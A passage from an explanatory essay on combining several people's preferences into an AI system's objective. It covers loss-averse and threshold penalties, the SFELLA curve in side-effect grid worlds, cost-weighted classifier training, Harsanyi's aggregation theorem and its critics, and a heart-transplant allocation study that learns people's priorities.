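|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
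| 6 | 12 | 1 | 4 | **17** |
| 8 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

The old compromise of 5 is now a poor choice, since it annoys Ana without helping Chloe. The best setting is 6, and the next best is far away at 2. A program that started at 2 and searched in small steps would stay there, because each step up makes the total worse until the setting reaches 6. Ordinary linear programming can't handle such a jump either. A designer can be fairly sure that a middle setting is sensible with V-shaped penalties, but with thresholds it may be better to satisfy one side properly.

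The hardest case for these methods is when a person's target for one setting depends on another setting. Ana may want a caution setting of 2 when the assistant only drafts emails, since she reads them before they go out. If it can also send them, she may want 9. A designer who adds a penalty for caution to a separate penalty for the power to send emails cannot represent this at any penalty rates, because the sum gives Ana the same best level of caution whether or not the assistant can send emails. The designer would need a penalty that covers both settings together, and would have to ask Ana about combinations of them. Ten settings with three levels each have 59,049 combinations.

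## Reward functions and training losses that punish one kind of error more

Suppose a designer has learned that Ana minds a point of too much caution three times as much as a point of too little. The designer can build that factor of three into the reward that an agent learns to collect. If the system includes a model that predicts what Ana wants, the factor can go into the training loss, the formula that scores the model's errors while it learns. The designer can also leave the factor out of training and apply it only when the system picks a setting. A model that learned perfectly would lead to the same choices either way, but real models learn imperfectly, so the choices can differ.

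### A loss-averse curve for several objectives

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted an agent with several objectives to avoid doing very badly on any of them. A plain sum lets a big gain on one objective pay for a big loss on another, while maximin ignores everything except the worst score. They looked for something in between, and passed each objective's score *x* through a curve before adding. They called the most successful curve SFELLA, for "split-function exp-log loss aversion":

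f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 1 adds 0.69 to the total, while a loss of 1 subtracts 1.72. A gain of 3 adds 1.39, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.09.

The team tested the curve in four small grid worlds from earlier research on side effects. In each, the agent receives one reward for performance and another for leaving its surroundings intact. A score hidden from the agent also penalises damage that remains at the end.

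In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. When it holds two, it sometimes drops one, which breaks. Unbreakable Bottles is the same except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take more steps and push it to a spot where the push can be undone. In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by walking around.

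The rival method sets a threshold for the side-effect objective and considers performance only once the agent has reached it. The table gives the average hidden score over 5,000 practice episodes, with 100 repeats of each test:

| Task | SFELLA | Threshold method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | **6.54** | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | **28.76** |
| Doors | **4.38** | 3.87 | −0.47 |
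| Sokoban | −10.29 | **10.76** | −14.97 |

SFELLA's advantage over the threshold method was mostly speed. By the end of training, the two methods did equally well in every task except Sokoban, where SFELLA scored about 4 and the threshold method 40. The threshold agent was slow in the breakable bottles task because it sometimes stalled while holding two bottles, when every move that would finish the task was too risky.

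The failure in Sokoban was largely due to the choice of units. When the team multiplied the side-effect reward by 10, SFELLA's practice score rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the threshold method's. But multiplying it by 100 in Breakable Bottles lowered SFELLA's score from 6.54 to −3.49. Smith and colleagues' general formula has a scaling factor for each objective. They left these factors at 1 but suggested that a person could set them or an agent could learn them.

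All of these sums run over objectives, and the researchers could tell from the hidden score when the scales were wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest that each term could instead stand for one person's preferences, so that the curve would promote fairness between people. They also offer the curve as a cautious response to the lack of any exact conversion rate between moral values. But adding the transformed scores still uses a conversion rate of one to one. If the terms stand for Ana's and Ben's preferences, researchers have no hidden score to check that rate against.

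With SFELLA, the agent learned a separate estimate of future reward for each objective and applied the curve to these estimates when choosing an action, rather than to the rewards themselves. Each estimate is an average over possible outcomes, so a coin toss between +3 and −3 is estimated at 0, and the curve gives it 0. Applying the curve to each outcome first and then averaging would give about −8.9. The method would therefore guard against a plan that is bad for Ben on average, but not against a gamble with his welfare that has a good average outcome.

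### Losses need a zero point

A loss is a fall below zero, and somebody has to say where zero is. Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 4 and −1, while option Y gives each of them 1. The table compares a plain sum with a sum that counts losses three times:

| Version | Plain sum: X | Plain sum: Y | Losses tripled: X | Losses tripled: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | **3** | 2 | 1 | **2** |
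| 1 added to the second person's utilities | **4** | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| 1 added to both people's utilities | **5** | 4 | **5** | 4 |

The plain sum picks X every time, but the loss-averse sum switches from Y to X, even though nobody's own choices would change. The loss-averse sum therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. The last row shows that moving both zeros together doesn't solve the problem, so the designer also needs a reason to put the zero at a given level of welfare.

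SFELLA's smoother curve has the same weakness. It ranks Y above X on the original numbers, but X above Y once we add more than about 1.33 to the second person's utilities. Smith and colleagues also tested a purely exponential curve, 1 − e^(−x). With that curve, shifting the zero point of one person's utilities has exactly the same effect on the ranking as changing that person's weight. For example, adding 0.69 to all of Ben's utilities halves his weight.

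Ana's two penalty rates for the caution setting don't require comparing her level of welfare with everyone else's, because adding a constant to her dissatisfaction doesn't change which setting has the lowest total. A designer does need that comparison when taking a number that already measures Ana's welfare and applying one rate above zero and another below it.

Smith and colleagues set zero at the result of taking no action. This is a sensible baseline for an agent that should avoid doing damage, but when the system weighs one person's welfare against another's, it can protect whoever is already comfortable. Suppose a housing system has one engineer to send out. Ben's heating has failed, and Ana is waiting for a minor repair. Sending the engineer to Ben would raise his welfare by 2 and lower Ana's by 1. If zero is the present situation and welfare below zero counts three times, the total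 is 2 − 3 = −1, and the system does nothing. If zero is instead a decent standard of housing, with Ben at −3 and Ana at 2, his gain counts as 6 and her loss as 1, so the system sends the engineer to Ben.

Another of the team's formulas was meant to avoid part of the difficulty. It left performance scores untransformed, so they needed no zero point, and squared only the damage, where zero naturally means no damage. In the tests it did no better than a plain sum. The damage scores in the grid worlds measured the change in damage from one step to the next instead of the amount of damage, so they could rise above zero, which the formula treated as their maximum.

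Rewards learned from people's comparisons of a language model's responses have no natural zero either. Developers often fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Its method adds less and less reward for further improvements, so it first has to pick a reference response for each prompt as the baseline.

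*KTO* (2024) makes the training loss asymmetric by giving desirable and undesirable responses separate weights. Its reference point is an estimate of how far the model has moved from its starting version, which may work well for training but isn't a level of anyone's welfare. The weights also apply to kinds of response rather than to people, so they don't show whose complaint matters more.

### Later work on targets and balance

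Pihlakas has since moved towards objectives with a target, for which zero can at least mean "no deviation". *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced eight test environments in which an agent can fail by overshooting a target, neglecting one objective for another or using up a shared resource. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned some of these themes into text-only tests for language models. In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model received separate penalties for too little and too much, each 10 points per unit once the quantity was more than 10 units from the target.

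In many of the 100-step runs, the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted, for instance into pushing one quantity ever higher while the penalties mounted. Both are small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. They only read their rewards as text and were not trained on them. Telling a model about a penalty may not make it act on the penalty for long.

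Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that targets also help with the "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary being who gets so much from every resource that a utilitarian would give it everything. With targets, more is not always better, so there is nothing to maximise without limit. This holds for gains, but a person with very steep penalties for missing a target can still pull a shared setting all the way to it, as Chloe did when we tripled her rates. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, which sets out Pihlakas's plans, describes a related danger. If a designer sets one target wrongly, an agent may damage its other objectives while chasing something it can't reach. If each objective represents a person, an error in Chloe's recorded target would harm Ana and Ben too.

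### Training with the costs or adjusting afterwards

Missing a case of pneumonia can be fatal, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so developers of diagnostic models often use a training loss that penalizes missed cases more. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this helps. They trained some models with a loss that gave pneumonia images 99 times the weight of images from any other class. They trained other models without this weighting and adjusted the predictions afterwards, multiplying each class's predicted probability by its weight and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. They then used the weighted loss to evaluate both kinds of model on new images.

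They used about 91,000 chest X-rays and, for ordinary photographs, two standard collections called CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated each training procedure five times, with these average results:

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
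| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

The models trained without the unequal penalties always did better on the loss that the other models were trained to minimize. The differences are smaller in the last column, which measures the final classifications rather than the predicted probabilities used in the loss. For cats, the loss was 27% lower, but the predicted labels hardly changed.

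Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating learning how likely each class is from choosing what to report. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing what to report. With a weight of 99 to 1, a model that gives pneumonia a 50% chance should report 99%, and one that gives it a 90% chance should report 99.9%. But because these reports are almost the same, learning to tell the two kinds of patients apart lowers the weighted loss only a little. Suppose the model could split a group of patients with a 50% chance of pneumonia into two equal groups, with chances of 10% and 90%. If the two class weights have the same sum in both losses, the split lowers the weighted loss by only about a twentieth as much as it lowers the unweighted loss.

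The neutral models did worse without the adjustment. Autor and colleagues argue that this counts against the alternative explanation that unweighted estimates are more precise, because the neutral models should then have done better even without the adjustment. The incentive explanation still isn't fully settled. The researchers note that weighting can increase the marginal reward for learning at extreme probabilities, and only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia. Earlier tests with two classes instead of many had also found much smaller effects.

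Other evidence supports the weaker conclusion that putting costs into training often doesn't help. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of doing so. On real datasets, none consistently beat standard training, and some results were worse. Cost-aware training clearly helped only on an artificial dataset.

Another practical reason to wait is that we may not know how much worse one error is than the other. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of syphilis testing, where a missed case is between 10 and 100 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If it is *k* times as bad, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), which is 9.1% if *k* is 10 and 1.0% if *k* is 100. A clinic with a neutral model can change the threshold immediately, whereas one that trained a model for a ratio of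 30 would have to undo that weighting or retrain.

The same flexibility is useful when people weigh errors differently. Suppose two patients each have a 5% chance of disease, and one thinks a missed case is 10 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, while the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. The same model can serve both, and only the second patient would be treated. As with separate caution settings for Ana and Chloe, nobody has to compare the two patients' welfare.

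When a decision affects several people, the study supports keeping the predictions for each person separate until the system has to choose. If a model were trained only on the playground's total of 11, nobody could reweight it later, because the total could have come from 6 for Ana and 5 for Ben or from 10 and 1. But Autor and colleagues tested weights only on classes of image, not on people. They mention that the engineer's objective might reflect the wishes of doctors, a hospital or a software company, but their analysis begins after somebody has turned those wishes into a single utility function. If the clinic has only one dose left for the two patients, anyone adjusting the predictions afterwards still needs a number for how much missing one patient's case matters compared with missing the other's.

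## Harsanyi's theorem as a recipe for an AI system's objective

Most of the methods so far end by adding up people's scores, and the usual justification is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi proved that a planner who is consistent about risk and respects unanimous preferences must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Some AI researchers have applied the theorem with an AI system as the planner.

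### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about lotteries over outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts. It assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the planner's do too. The axioms require that a person can compare any two lotteries, never prefers them in a circle, keeps the same preference if both lotteries gain the same chance of a third, and treats no outcome as so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the matter. The remaining assumption, Pareto indifference, is that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion in one line:

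u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here *u* is the planner's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the people's utilities, and a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant *b* doesn't affect any ranking. These assumptions allow zero or negative weights. Ruling those out requires also assuming that the planner prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit, to which we can add numbers. A planner gives Ana and Ben one fruit each. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so let those be worth 1 and 0 to each of them. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ana, which means that she finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry is worth 0.5 to Ben. For the planner, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. To find what an apple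 for Ana and a strawberry for Ben are worth to the planner, compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana gets an apple, Ben a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ana gets an apple, Ben a coconut | Ana gets a coconut, Ben a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ana has a 50% chance of an apple and Ben has a 50% chance of a strawberry, and each gets a coconut otherwise. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss, so the planner must be indifferent too. The apple and the strawberry together are therefore worth as much to the planner as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone.

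Let *v* be the planner's value for giving Ana a banana and Ben a coconut. Ana's apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of that banana, and Ben has a coconut either way, so the apple alone is worth 0.6*v*. If a banana for Ben and a coconut for Ana are worth *z*, Ben's strawberry alone is worth 0.5*z*. Together they are worth 0.6*v* + 0.5*z*, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. The same reasoning about two bananas shows that *v* + *z* = 1, but it doesn't determine *v*, which the planner could set at 0.5 or 0.99.

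This proof requires every combination of fruits to be possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption but did not state it until 1992. Other proofs do not use this assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit the same planner.

No real system will respect unanimity perfectly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that the theorem still holds approximately when violations are small. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the planner's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum of people's utilities is within ε/2 of the planner's utility for every option. This bound is informative only if ε is small compared with the planner's range of utilities.

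### What the theorem leaves open

For the town's vacant plot, Ana's utilities were 10 for the garden, 6 for the playground and 0 for the car park, while Ben's were 0, 5 and 8. There are six ways to rank the three options, and the theorem with positive weights rules out only the two that put the playground last. Both people prefer the playground to a coin toss between the garden and the car park (6 against 5 for Ana, 5 against 4 for Ben), so the planner can't consider it worse than both. If *w* is again the value of one of Ben's units in Ana's units, the other four rankings are all possible:

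| Value of *w* | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Garden, playground, car park |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | Playground, garden, car park |
| 1.25 to 2 | Playground, car park, garden |
| Above 2 | Car park, playground, garden |

Equal weights alone don't determine how much each person counts because their effect, like that of the caution setting, depends on the scale used for each person's numbers. Tripling Ben's numbers gives the same ranking as raising his weight from 1 to 3, so a planner who heavily favours him can still claim to use equal weights.

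Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves interpersonal comparisons at all. John Broome held that it assumes them, while Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from a planner's ranking if we judge that ranking fair. Jake Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) that the theorem neither assumes nor implies them, because the weights can have units of their own. The weights would then work much like prices, which let us add the cost of a kilo of potatoes to the cost of a pint of beer without judging whether a kilo is larger than a pint. Even on this view, someone still has to choose the weights.

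A planner's choices can reveal more if the planner breaks one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine. Giving it to either patient is equally good, so a planner who satisfies the expected-utility axioms sees no advantage in tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, studies planners who can prefer the toss, including one who mixes the average utility with the utility of the worst-off person. If there are two people and the planner weights these two parts equally, each unit of utility counts 0.75 for the worse-off person and 0.25 for the other. The planner's exchange rate between the two people's utilities changes from 3:1 to 1:3 wherever the planner regards them as equally well off. An observer who finds enough of these points can work out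 how the planner scales both people's utilities.

Under Harsanyi's own assumptions, no such points exist. Even when they do exist, they show only how the planner compares people, and that comparison may not match how well off those people are.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi's separate argument, first published in 1953, does produce equal weights. In it, an observer has to choose for a group and has an equal chance of becoming any member, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If the observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the best choice is the one with the highest average utility. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi thought this argument made an extra assumption of equality unnecessary.

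The equal weights come from the equal chances, but the common scale comes from the observer's judgments about whether it is better, for example, to be Ana with a garden or Ben with a car park. Suppose she finds those two lives equally good, and also finds being Ana with a car park and being Ben with a garden equally bad. Ben's range of 8 units then matches Ana's range of 10, so *w* is 1.25. The playground wins, and the garden and the car park tie for second. An observer who judged the lives differently would get another value of *w*. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, but he thought they would help the worst-off first.

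Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a different condition to the 1955 theorem, which is that two outcomes count as equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of welfare. The planner must then use the same function from welfare to utility for everyone, which gives equal weights a definite meaning. But to apply the condition, a designer must first compare levels of welfare between people, judging when Ana and Ben are equally well off.

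### Whether lottery choices measure welfare

Sen raised another objection, which the economist John Weymark developed. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries, and they need not be proportional to welfare. Suppose we could measure welfare directly and found that everyone's utility was its square root. Compare an outcome in which two people each have a welfare of 5 with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. A planner who adds up these utilities satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions but prefers the equal outcome, while a utilitarian who adds up welfare is indifferent between the two.

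People with this utility function would also rather have a welfare of 5 for certain than toss a coin for 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem remains significant even if Sen is right, because it links the planner's attitude to inequality with people's attitude to risk. The planner must be neutral about how welfare is distributed if people are neutral about risks to their welfare, and must give priority to the worse-off if people avoid such risks.

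Harsanyi never accepted the objection, replying that Sen wanted to base decisions on these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he considered an elaborate camouflage. Broome offered a better defence. He doubted that we have a clear idea of how much better one life is than another, even when we can tell which is better, and suggested using lotteries to define the amounts. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, develops a similar reply with an analogy. Movers can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in a doorway, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If amounts of "well-being" were just as unsettled, Harsanyi was entitled to pick the lottery measure, because there was no independent quantity it had to match.

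On the lottery measure, a coin toss that either doubles a person's welfare or reduces it to zero is exactly as good for that person as keeping what they have, which Broome acknowledged is odd. But the alternatives also build in assumptions. Some health economists ask how many people in one condition would matter as much as one person in another, which assumes that we should add up welfare across people. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which assigns more welfare to people who notice finer differences.

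Greaves's defence applies only to comparing gains within one person's life. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* sum of welfare. A designer persuaded by her argument could use Ana's lottery choices to measure Ana's gains and Ben's to measure his, but would still have no way to compare her gains with his.

### An AI system as the planner

The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on the theorem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) when he moves from machines that serve one person to machines that serve many. An earlier forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applied it to "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The theorem is appealing in both cases because a designer who wants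 a system to be consistent under uncertainty and to respect unanimous preferences is committed to some set of weights, even if no one writes them down.

Researchers who train language models on human feedback have cited the theorem more briefly. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to recover a population's average utility, and they use Harsanyi's theorem to justify that target. Their version adds the condition that the planner treats users symmetrically, which turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. This works only if the users' utilities are already on the same scale.

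In the paper, that scale comes from the model of how people choose. Aouad and colleagues assume that random noise of the same size affects every user's choices, so they measure utility by how consistently a person chooses. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are for definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries. The theorem may justify adding up utilities of some kind, but it doesn't show that these are the right ones to average.

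### Utility monsters and malicious preferences

People usually cite Nozick's utility monster as an objection to adding up welfare. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the monster also raises the problem of scale, because lottery choices can't show that someone is a monster. Nebel points out that an argument that monsters exist also needs a premise beyond Harsanyi's, such as that utilities have no upper limit.

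The harm from a wrong scale depends on how quickly people's gains diminish. Suppose a system divides ten hours of a tutor's time between Ana and Ben. If every hour is worth 1 to Ana and 1.1 to Ben, however many they already have, giving Ben all ten produces the highest total. If every hour is worth the same to both, every split has the same total, so maximizing it gives no reason to share equally. But if each person's utility is the logarithm of their hours, the weighted total is highest when the hours are split in proportion to the weights. Weights of 1 and 1.1 then give Ana 4.8 hours and Ben 5.2. If Ben were a utility monster with a hundred times Ana's weight, she would get about six minutes.

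Another problem arises when people want others to do badly. Russell describes a person's utility as their own well-being plus everyone else's, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much the person cares. Suppose Ana is indifferent to Ben's well-being but Ben has a coefficient of −0.5 for hers. If W is well-being and both utilities have a weight of 1, the sum is:

W(Ana) + [W(Ben) − 0.5 · W(Ana)] = 0.5 · W(Ana) + W(Ben)

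Ben's spite has halved the weight on Ana's well-being. If three people felt this way about her, the weight would be −0.5, and the system could raise the total by hurting her.

Harsanyi proposed excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt somebody else. Russell cautiously favours removing negative coefficients on other people's well-being. This seems right, but it conflicts with the theorem's unanimity assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a coefficient of −2 on the other's well-being. If both have a well-being of 3, each has a utility of 3 − 6 = −3, whereas if both have a well-being of 0, each has a utility of 0. They therefore both prefer the outcome in which both have lower well-being. A designer who overrules them can still apply the theorem to their edited preferences, but can't use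 it to decide how to edit them.

Envy is harder to exclude than malice. Suppose Ana loses half a unit of utility for each unit by which Ben is better off than she is. Her utility is then W(Ana) − 0.5 · [W(Ben) − W(Ana)], or 1.5 · W(Ana) − 0.5 · W(Ben). The coefficient on Ben's well-being is negative, just as it would be if she wished him harm. But she might be objecting to an unfair division, and a program that removed every negative coefficient would remove that objection too.

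Kindness also changes the weights. If Ana has a coefficient of 0.5 for Ben and he has none for her, the sum is W(Ana) + 1.5 · W(Ben). The system then favours Ben because Ana is generous. Excluding only malicious preferences would not remove this effect.

### When people agree because their beliefs conflict

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, but an AI system's stakeholders often disagree about facts. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated this problem in 2004 with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose each man values a win at 1, no duel at 0 and a loss at −5, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But the duel has a positive expected value for a man only if his actual chance of winning is above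 five sixths, and both men can't have chances that high.

Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In a related argument, which Greaves cites, Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont held that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler required the planner to respect unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities. Under these conditions, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's beliefs are a weighted average of people's beliefs. A planner who gives equal weight to the duellists' beliefs assigns each man a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, and therefore opposes the duel.

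In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a system must do to respect unanimity even when beliefs differ. Suppose Ana and Ben share a system that will choose between the garden and the car park in the autumn, and each gets 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry summer, and Ben thinks 20%. A coin toss in the autumn would be worth 0.5 to each. If the system instead commits to choosing Ana's favourite after a dry summer and Ben's after a wet one, each of them expects 0.8. Both prefer this commitment, so a system that respects unanimity can't use the coin toss.

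Critch proved that such a system has to multiply each person's original weight by the probability that person gave to what has since happened. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana thought a dry summer four times as likely as Ben did, the ratio of their weights is 4:1 in Ana's favour after a dry summer. After three dry summers with the same forecasts, it is 64:1.

This rule could help rivals agree to share a system, because each expects to gain influence. But their agreement resembles the duel, since at most one of them can be right about the summer. Ben may later have almost no say over a car park because he predicted the weather badly. The rule is therefore easier to defend as a way to secure agreement than as a way to look after people afterwards.

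### Learning the weights from past decisions

If the theorem can't supply the weights, we might infer them from a decision-maker's past choices. Suppose the town built the playground. On Ana's and Ben's original scales, a consistent planner who made that choice had a *w* between 0.8 and 2. Suppose the town later chose a bench, worth 3 to Ana and nothing to Ben, over a bicycle rack, worth 2 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Then 3 is more than 2*w*, so *w* is below 1.5. Each decision can narrow the range further.

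Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that the decision-maker ranks options by a power mean of people's utilities:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The utilities are positive and the weights add up to 1. At *p* = 1 the formula is Harsanyi's weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes a product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and as *p* approaches −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. A lower *p* therefore gives more priority to the worst-off. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' similar formula a higher exponent did this, because the formula measured distances from what people want.

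The algorithm has to learn *p* and, unless someone supplies them, the weights. Its data are the utilities that each option gives to each person, along with either the decision-maker's welfare score for each option or a choice between two options. Pardeshi and colleagues proved upper bounds on the number of examples that are enough for a given accuracy. For *n* people, the bounds grow as follows:

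| Data | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare score for each option | No growth with *n* | *n* log *n* |
| A choice between two options | log *n* | *n* log *n* |

Going from 18 people to 1,000 multiplies log *n* by about 2.4 and *n* log *n* by about 130. If a fraction ρ of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

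Pardeshi and colleagues ran their experiments on data from a US nonprofit that arranges deliveries of donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and staff, would value sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues combined these estimates with an invented decision-maker, who had random weights and a *p* of 2.72 in one test and −1.62 in another. The algorithm tried many values of *p* and searched for the best weights at each. It came closer to the decision-maker's weights with more data and less noise, although its estimates of *p* varied more when it saw only choices between pairs.

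The method can therefore recover weights from somebody who follows a power mean. The experiments didn't use the nonprofit's own decisions, so they didn't test whether real officials are that consistent. Pardeshi and colleagues also warn that the method could require too much computation to be practical for a whole country.

The learned weights still depend on the scales of the utilities, which the method takes as given and assumes to lie within one common range. If we multiply Ben's utilities by *k*, we can reproduce the same rankings by dividing his weight by *k* to the power *p* and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. Tripling his utilities cuts his weight relative to Ana's to a third if *p* is 1, but triples it if *p* is −1. A learned weight of 0.5 for Ben therefore doesn't show that he counted for half. This kind of rescaling leaves the exponent unchanged, but changing where someone's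 zero lies does not. Moving Ben's utilities from 1 and 2 to 11 and 12 changes the ratio between them, and no new weight can make up for that in every decision.

None of this matters much if the aim is only to imitate the decision-maker, since the weights and scales together reproduce the same choices. But imitation also repeats the decision-maker's mistakes. If a housing office has always repaired heating first for the tenants who complained most, its record will be consistent with a low weight for tenants who rarely complained, and a system that learns from the record will keep leaving them until last.

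## A heart transplant policy built from 26 people's priorities

Designers who don't want to copy past decisions can ask people for their priorities instead. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for allocating donor hearts in the United States, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They learned the priorities of 26 people, averaged them into one objective and trained a policy to optimize it.

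Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked which of two patients should come first, or which characteristics of patients should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends, since someone can want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing which ranking of patients would achieve that. They asked instead about six results of the whole system. The weights below belong to outcomes, not to people:

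| Outcome | Scale, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
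| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

### About forty questions each

Each question showed two sets of results in ordinary units, and the respondent picked one or said they were too close to call. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A, 0.7 more life years per heart and slightly shorter journeys. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities.

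The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If w₁ to w₆ are the weights in the order of the table, someone who picks B reveals that

0.04w₁ + 0.28w₂ + 0.01w₅ + 0.05w₆ > 0.03w₃ + 0.09w₄

Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. For up to 30 questions, the program picks pairs of options that are about equally good under its current best guess, so that either answer rules out many of the remaining weights. If the weights are still too uncertain, it eliminates candidates in batches from a list of millions. The respondents needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8.

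Everyone then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly. The figure rises to 91.2% if wrong predictions count as right when the two options' predicted utilities differ by no more than 0.1. This allowance is generous, because the best two practical policies in the study differ by only 0.011.

Thirteen respondents had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which might have picked up a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate. The best model correctly predicted 79.2% of the test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. So a weighted sum seems to describe each person's choices reasonably well, at least for these people and these questions.

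### What the policy achieved

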